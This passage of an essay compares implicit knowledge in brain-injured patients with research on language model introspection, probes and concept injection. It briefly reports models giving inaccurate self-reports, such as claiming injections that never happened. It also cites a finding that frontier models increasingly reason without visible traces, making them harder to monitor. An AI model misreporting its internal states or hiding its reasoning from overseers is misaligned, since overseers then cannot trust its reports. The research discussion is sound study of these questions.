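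Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the game to beat both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer, which it cannot see, was wrong, and it has to give a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Still, random guessing, deliberately implausible answers or added noise could not easily explain the results of several OpenAI models. Newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study date from August 2025, so current models may have more of this ability.

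### How a model's report differs from a patient's

Developers more or less adjust a model until it gives the preferred descriptions of its internal states. People also learn from others how to talk about their minds, but nobody adjusted GY's brain until he gave the preferred descriptions of his vision. Lindsey found that versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals sometimes claimed to detect injections that had not happened, while the released versions did not. The role a model is playing also affects its reports. When Macar and colleagues asked Gemma to write a story about an AI reporting its internal state, the AI in the story claimed to detect injections that had not happened.

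A model's reports about its intentions can also be manipulated. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if the researchers had also injected the concept of bread into its activity from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier activity, which is some evidence of introspection, but when it accepted the word as intended, it was wrong about where the word had come from.

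A patient can usually compare the impaired ability with an intact one, as GY can with the good half of his visual field. FE could presumably remember recognising his wife before his injury. Someone with developmental prosopagnosia has no such memory, but can notice that other people recognise faces more easily. A language model has no area in which its reports are known to be reliable, and no memory of an earlier self. It is therefore unclear what it is comparing its state with when it calls something unusual.

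Researchers can make some of these comparisons themselves by running a model on identical text with and without an injection, or by comparing versions saved during training, as Rubin and colleagues did. They can check a report this way only when they know what they have changed, and Lindsey warns that injection puts a model in a situation unlike ordinary use. A model's written reasoning is also evidence, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

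## What would justify attributing implicit knowledge to a system

Researchers have inferred unreported information from sweating, reaction times, guesses and the hidden states of language models. If the same mechanism had failed in all the patients, researchers could look for that failure in other systems, but if the causes differ, they need criteria that do not depend on any particular mechanism.

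### Whether the human cases share a cause

The psychologist Daniel Schacter introduced a model of how memory relates to awareness in *On the relation between memory and consciousness* (1989). In *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness* (1990), he discussed how far the model could explain prosopagnosia, blindsight and other disorders.

In Schacter's model, the brain has separate modules for different kinds of knowledge. A module can directly influence what a person says or does. It also sends its output to a shared conscious awareness system, and the person becomes aware of the output only if it activates that system. Damage to the awareness system would affect awareness of everything, but PH lost only the conscious recognition of faces. Schacter therefore proposed that an injury can cut the connection between the awareness system and a single module. De Haan, Bauer and Greve's diagram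 of face recognition uses the same idea.

The awareness system also leads to an executive system, which starts voluntary actions. This fits the finding that people with blindsight rarely use their remaining vision unless asked. It fits less well with DB's ability to point at lights, since pointing on request is also voluntary. Perhaps the request started the movement and the disconnected module only steered it.

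Recent events still affect people with amnesia, even though they cannot remember them. A patient who has read "table" in a list of words may deny having seen any list, yet be more likely than before to complete "tab" as "table". The memory of reading the list could be intact but disconnected from awareness. Schacter recognised that a simpler explanation is often available. The patient may have lost the information about when and where he read the word, so it comes to mind with no sense of remembering, as it might for anyone.

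To show a disconnection, researchers would have to find that the time and place still affected the patient's responses although he could not report them. In 1990 Schacter knew of no such evidence. He thought PH's responses to faces were perhaps the best evidence for a disconnection in any disorder. In *Implicit knowledge*, Schacter (1992) also considered whether a damaged face system could produce these responses by itself, as Farah's network did. He acknowledged that there was little experimental evidence for a "consciousness module".

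Schacter extended the model to anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own impairment and may, for example, deny that a limb is paralysed. A disconnected module sends nothing to the awareness system, and an undamaged but inactive module sends almost nothing, so the patient might have no sign that anything was wrong. Schacter worked out the details for memory loss but not for paralysis.

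If this is right, patients whose implicit knowledge results from a disconnection should also tend to be unaware of their impairment. But GY knows he is blind on one side, and KC, an amnesic patient with strong implicit memory, seemed to know his memory was poor. These cases do not support the model, but they do not refute it either, because patients can learn about an impairment from its consequences.

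In Phillips and Block (2016), *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, a written exchange with Ian Phillips, Ned Block argues that perception can be unconscious for different reasons. He calls this the "Anna Karenina" view, after the novel's opening line, because he holds that all conscious perceptions are alike but each unconscious perception is unconscious in its own way. He thinks conscious perception depends on signals that pass back and forth between brain areas, and that many things can interrupt these signals. He cites a review that describes 24 ways of making visual processing unconscious.

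The patients' results also suggest separate causes. PH was close to chance at choosing the familiar face from a pair, whereas GY can be almost perfect in a forced choice. Extinction occurs only when a second stimulus is present, which suggests competition for attention rather than a permanently severed connection.

Amnesic patients typically have normal implicit memory, while implicit knowledge in blindsight and prosopagnosia is usually weaker than normal. Schacter inferred that amnesia leaves a separate memory system intact, whereas patients with blindsight or prosopagnosia may be using what remains of a damaged system.

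A shared awareness system could still exist, but it adds little to the separate accounts of these patients. Criteria for implicit knowledge should therefore concern how a system's information, responses and reports are related. Researchers can examine this in machines as well as in people.

### What a direct test has to achieve

Reingold and Merikle (1988), in *Using direct and indirect measures to study perception without awareness*, discuss two conditions that a direct test must meet to show that information is unconscious. The test must be exhaustive, meaning it detects all the relevant information the subject is conscious of, and exclusive, meaning unconscious information does not affect it.

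Suppose an experimenter flashes words briefly. Participants score at chance on a direct test, in which they have to pick the word they were shown, but they respond faster to a related word that follows. If the direct test is not exhaustive, it may have missed a conscious impression of the word. If the test is not exclusive, unconscious information could help participants pick the right word, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that they had consciously seen it.

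A test of awareness should be exhaustive, detecting all of a person's conscious knowledge, and exclusive, detecting only conscious knowledge. Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. A yes/no question may not be exhaustive, because people with a high criterion may answer "no" even when they are somewhat aware of the stimulus. A forced choice avoids that problem but may not be exclusive, because people told to guess may also draw on unconscious information.

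Schacter points out that researchers have used forced choice in conflicting ways. In studies of prosopagnosia, they have taken a score at chance as evidence that the patient is unaware of whose face it is, but in studies of blindsight they have taken a high score as evidence of unconscious vision. If success in a forced choice proved awareness, GY would be aware of the stimuli he denies seeing, and his blindsight would not count as unconscious vision.

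People can also pass a direct test without being aware of the feature it is supposed to measure. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, imagine a participant who has to say whether a briefly shown figure was a square or a diamond. She never sees its shape, but she answers correctly because she consciously notices a flicker at one spot on the screen whenever it is a square. GY may have done something similar when he told red from green by how strong a feeling each gave him.

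A single test also may not measure everything a person experiences. Schmidt and Biafora discuss a study by Koster and colleagues in which 24 trained observers saw a square or a diamond and then, after a variable delay, a second figure that made the first harder to see. As the delay increased, the observers became worse on average at identifying the first shape. But when the two shapes differed, they became more likely to report seeing one rotate into the other. An experimenter who tested only shape identification would have missed this change in their experience.

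Nobody has shown that any test meets both of Reingold and Merikle's conditions, and it is hard to see how anyone could. To check that a test misses no conscious information, researchers would need another way to find out what the subject is conscious of. They would then have to show that that method misses nothing too.

Reingold and Merikle therefore propose comparing a direct and an indirect test that are identical except for their instructions. This assumes only that people use relevant conscious information at least as well when the instructions ask for it directly. If they nevertheless do better on the indirect test, some of the information they used must have been unconscious.

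Greve and Bauer's patient with prosopagnosia showed this pattern. In a standard two-alternative forced choice, his scores correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.11 when he had to pick the familiar face and 0.74 when he had to pick the one he preferred. But the assumption could be wrong in his case, since he may not have realised that consciously liking a face was a clue that it was familiar.

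Another method looks for conditions that change the two scores in opposite directions. Suppose that both scores depend only on the amount of conscious information, x, and that neither falls when x rises:

- direct score = f(x)
- indirect score = g(x)

If both scores depend only on conscious information, a lower direct score in condition B than in condition A means there is less conscious information in B, so the indirect score cannot be higher in B. If it is higher, at least one of the scores depends on something else.

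Schmidt and Biafora cite an experiment in which a hidden figure had a growing effect on response times while people became worse at identifying it. Arguing from this pattern has the advantage of not requiring a score of zero on the direct measure. However, a different conscious cue, such as the flicker in the imaginary experiment, could have influenced the response times.

### Criteria drawn from the cases

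No direct test is known to be perfect, so attributing implicit knowledge has to rest on several kinds of evidence. The cases of patients and language models suggest six criteria.

A system's response should depend on the specific content that researchers attribute to it. In the burning house experiment, shading put patients off a picture about as much as fire did, so their choices are weaker evidence of specific content than LF's skin response to the correct name.

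The direct and indirect tests should need the same information. Researchers learned this from patients with extinction, who could match pictures they could not name. That difference disappeared when Farah and her colleagues made the naming test easier. Schmidt and Biafora add that both tests must concern the same feature. If the colour of a hidden figure speeds up a response, experimenters have to test whether people were aware of its colour. A person could see the figure's colour without identifying its shape, or notice that something had appeared without seeing its colour.

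GY's case shows that researchers also have to rule out a conservative response criterion. An extremely liberal criterion can be just as misleading, as with the small language model that answered "yes" to every question about validity.

To have implicit knowledge, a system must itself use the information. Scans showing that GK's brain responded to missed faces can't establish this alone, nor can a probe that decodes information from a language model's hidden states.

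The system should be able to report comparable information under other conditions. Otherwise its failure to report is uninformative. A simple thermostat's switch depends on the temperature, which the thermostat cannot report, but few people would say that it has implicit knowledge of the temperature. GY reports lights in the good half of his visual field, so his failure to report them in the other half is informative. This criterion became more important with language models, since Qwen2.5 32B denied almost every injection until researchers added a document to its prompt.

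Finally, researchers should find the effect in more than one subject. The famous burning house result came from one woman's choices, and Moore and colleagues found that the pattern is uncommon in neglect.

The table applies the criteria to seven cases. "Comparable reports" means reports of similar information in other conditions.

| Case | Specific content | Same information in both tests | Extreme criterion ruled out | System uses the information | Comparable reports | More than one subject |
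|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF's skin responses to names | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in sweating | Yes | Similar effects in some patients |
| PH's slower responses to names | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Similar effects in some patients |
| Choosing the house without flames | No | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Neglect patients' errors when told to avoid a word | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a group of ten |
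| GY's correct guesses | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, when prompted | Yes | Yes, but awareness varies |
| Facts that a probe reads from a language model | Probably | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Injections that Qwen2.5 32B denied | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only shown with added text | Yes, with added text | Varies by model |

Some entries are matters of judgement. PH's test with names and his attempts to sort faces both concerned people's occupations, but a small amount of information might slow his response to a name without being enough for him to sort a face. Training on labelled answers may have given the probe for factual questions an advantage over the models' output scores. Qwen's hidden states were a more reliable guide to whether a concept had been injected than to which concept it was.

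No case meets all six criteria without qualification. A high threshold for reporting cannot explain LF's and PH's results, but the information affected them only in ways they did not control. GY deliberately uses information about the stimuli he denies seeing, but it is uncertain whether he is unaware of them.

### When information belongs to the individual

Phillips (2018), in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, argues that there is a principled trade-off between showing that a person perceived a stimulus and showing that he was not conscious of it. A person who can use a stimulus to choose correctly may be conscious of it but have a high criterion for saying so. If he scores at chance, consciousness is easier to rule out, but we lose the best reason for thinking that he, and not just some part of his brain, perceived the stimulus. Phillips suggests that anything that qualifies as perception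 by the individual may also be conscious.

This argument relies on Burge's definition of perception as "objective sensory representation by the individual". By "objective", Burge means that perception represents things in the world and not just the stimulation of the senses. The main evidence for this is perceptual constancy, the ability to represent a property as the same when the stimulation changes. For example, a white page looks white in both daylight and yellowish lamplight, although it reflects different light in each.

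Burge thinks people with blindsight perceive things in this sense, some of them without consciousness. Phillips questions whether they have constancies at all. He cites work in which DB matched coloured stimuli only by the wavelength of the light, and GY detected movement only from changes in brightness, without tracking changes in an object's position or shape. If people with blindsight lack constancies, blindsight may not be perception by Burge's own standard, but it could still provide knowledge. Someone who can reliably say which way a patch of light moved has information about the world, even if he cannot perceive objects in his blind field.

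Other experiments show colour constancy with little sign that the individual perceived anything. Norman, Akins and Kentridge showed people a coloured figure that they could not detect, then a second figure whose colour they had to name. People answered about 25 milliseconds faster when the two surfaces had the same colour, even though a change in the lighting had altered the light reaching the eye. Phillips accepts this as arguably good evidence that the brain represented the surface colour unconsciously. But the hidden figure may only have helped the visual system process the next one faster, and nothing suggests that people could have used its colour to decide anything.

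Block thinks that some unconscious responses do belong to the person. His main example uses continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a rapidly changing pattern and the other a still picture. The person may be aware only of the pattern for several seconds. In a 2006 study by Jiang and colleagues, the suppressed picture showed a nude on one side and a scrambled image on the other. The researchers then briefly showed a tilted patch of stripes on one side. People judge the tilt more accurately where they are attending, so the researchers could use accuracy to tell whether the nude had attracted or repelled attention. Nude men usually repelled the attention of heterosexual men but not of heterosexual women or gay men. The researchers excluded anyone who reported a difference between the two sides.

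Block argues that sexual preferences belong to the whole person, so a response that reflects them does too. Phillips replies that the role the information plays matters more than what it is about. A person's pupils also respond to erotic pictures in line with their preferences, but the person does not decide to widen them. Block answers that attention and imagery affect the pupils too, so the response is not a simple reflex. He also denies that information must be available for deliberate action to belong to the person. Phillips agrees that such availability is not strictly necessary, but says that without it there is no positive reason to attribute the information to the person.

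The disagreement between Block and Phillips affects how to interpret FE's sweating, which was strongest for people he loved. On Block's view, a response that reflects what matters to FE is some reason to say that FE himself recognised them. Phillips says that skin responses are not actions of the person. They come from the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as sweating. FE's choices between photographs avoid this objection, but he may have made them with a weak conscious impression of familiarity.

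Phillips also argues that experiments alone may not settle whether perception can be unconscious. He compares perception with gold. A gold ring is made of atoms of the element, but a single atom is not golden, so someone might deny that it is gold in the everyday sense. Similarly, psychologists might discover a brain state that can occur with or without consciousness but counts as perception in the everyday sense only when it is conscious. Block and Burge would say that the state is perception either way. Philosophers could agree on every result about GY and still disagree about whether such a state is perception when it is unconscious.

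### Information isolated from reasoning

The philosopher Stephen Stich proposed a different test in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). A subdoxastic state contains information that affects a person's thinking but is not a belief. Speakers of a language can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, and Stich accepts that they may do this using rules stored in the mind. But most speakers cannot state the rules or reason with them.

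Suppose a student believes that if a certain rule is part of English grammar, then a famous linguist is wrong. Her brain may use the rule every time she speaks, but this will not lead her to conclude that the linguist is wrong. She could draw that conclusion at once if she believed that the rule was part of English grammar. According to Stich, beliefs are usually accessible to consciousness and can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Subdoxastic states are largely isolated from this kind of reasoning.

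By this standard, PH probably did not believe that the face in front of him belonged to a politician. He could not use the information to sort the face by occupation, let alone infer that he might have seen the person in Parliament. LF's information about the right name was also isolated, since it affected his sweating but not his choice of name.

GY's information is less isolated. When told to press one key for upward movement and another for downward, he can combine the direction with the instruction. But he mostly failed to avoid the stripes in Persaud and Cowey's exclusion task, which suggests he could not use their location in every way he could use an ordinary belief. If Phillips's explanation of those errors is right, the information is less isolated than the errors suggest.

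Researchers could apply Stich's test to language models. In the invented example where the probe favours Anna Reed as the author of a novel but the model answers "Tom Hale", they could ask the model whether the author was a man or a woman, or which other books the author wrote. If the answers to many such questions fitted the authors the probe favoured rather than those the model named, and the model had not learned each answer separately, then the model could use the information the probe detected to answer other questions. If the answers always fitted Tom Hale, the information about Anna Reed would be isolated, assuming that it affected the model at all.

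A model could also fail this test with facts it reports easily. Calderon and colleagues found that models that knew a fact in one direction often could not produce it in the other. Isolation is therefore a matter of degree, and unreported information may be only somewhat more isolated than information the model reports.

### Which criteria concern knowledge, and whether any require a brain

Lack of awareness alone does not rule out knowledge. Even Phillips, who is sceptical about unconscious perception, accepts that beliefs persist in dreamless sleep. He holds that a belief is a lasting state that is never itself conscious but can lead to conscious thoughts. A sleeping woman still knows her husband's name and can recall it when she wakes, whereas FE could not recall his wife's name by looking at her face.

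Whether a system knows something depends mostly on whether it uses the information and whether its response depends on the specific content. If GY turned out to have faint conscious vision in his blind field, his answers would still show that he knew which way the spot moved, though he would be more aware of it than he says. Ruling out a conservative criterion therefore helps settle whether he is aware of the motion but matters little to whether he knows its direction.

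Matching the direct and indirect tests affects what we can conclude about both whether a subject has knowledge and whether he is aware of it. A patient who sees only an object's rough shape is aware of more than his failure to name it suggests, but he also does not know what the object is. The requirement for comparable reports mainly affects how we interpret a failure to report. The number of subjects affects how much confidence a result deserves and how widely it applies, but one person could have implicit knowledge that nobody else has.

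These distinctions allow different answers about the same patient. LF had implicit knowledge in the minimal sense, but Stich's test gives little reason to say he believed anything about whose face he was looking at. GY comes closer to knowing in the ordinary sense, because he can use the information to answer questions, though he seldom relies on it without being asked.

Each of the six criteria concerns what information a system has, how that information affects its responses, or what the system reports, so none of them requires a brain. Sweating requires skin, but experimenters measured it only because it was convenient. Augusto restricts knowledge to living things with a nervous system, and on that definition a language model cannot know anything. But none of the experiments on patients depended on this restriction, and someone who accepts it can still ask whether a model uses information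 that it does not report.

What counts as the whole system is less clear for a language model than for a person. A scanner that reads GK's brain activity is not part of GK, but a company could build a probe into a chatbot. When Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to choose among a model's answers, accuracy rose slightly. A chatbot that did the same would use information that the original model may never have used. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they are attributing knowledge to the model alone or to the model together with the software around it.

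Awareness is also harder to assess in a system without a brain like ours. Nobody doubts that GY's ordinary sight is conscious, but researchers do not know whether any of a language model's states are. A model that met all six criteria would use information that it did not report. This would not show that the information was unconscious in the way GY's may be, because the model might have no conscious states at all.

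Block points out that no scientific theory of consciousness is well confirmed, so even in people, judging whether a particular state is conscious depends on assumptions. Those assumptions are easier to defend when the experimenter and the subject have the same kind of brain, and the experimenter knows from experience what it is like to see a light.
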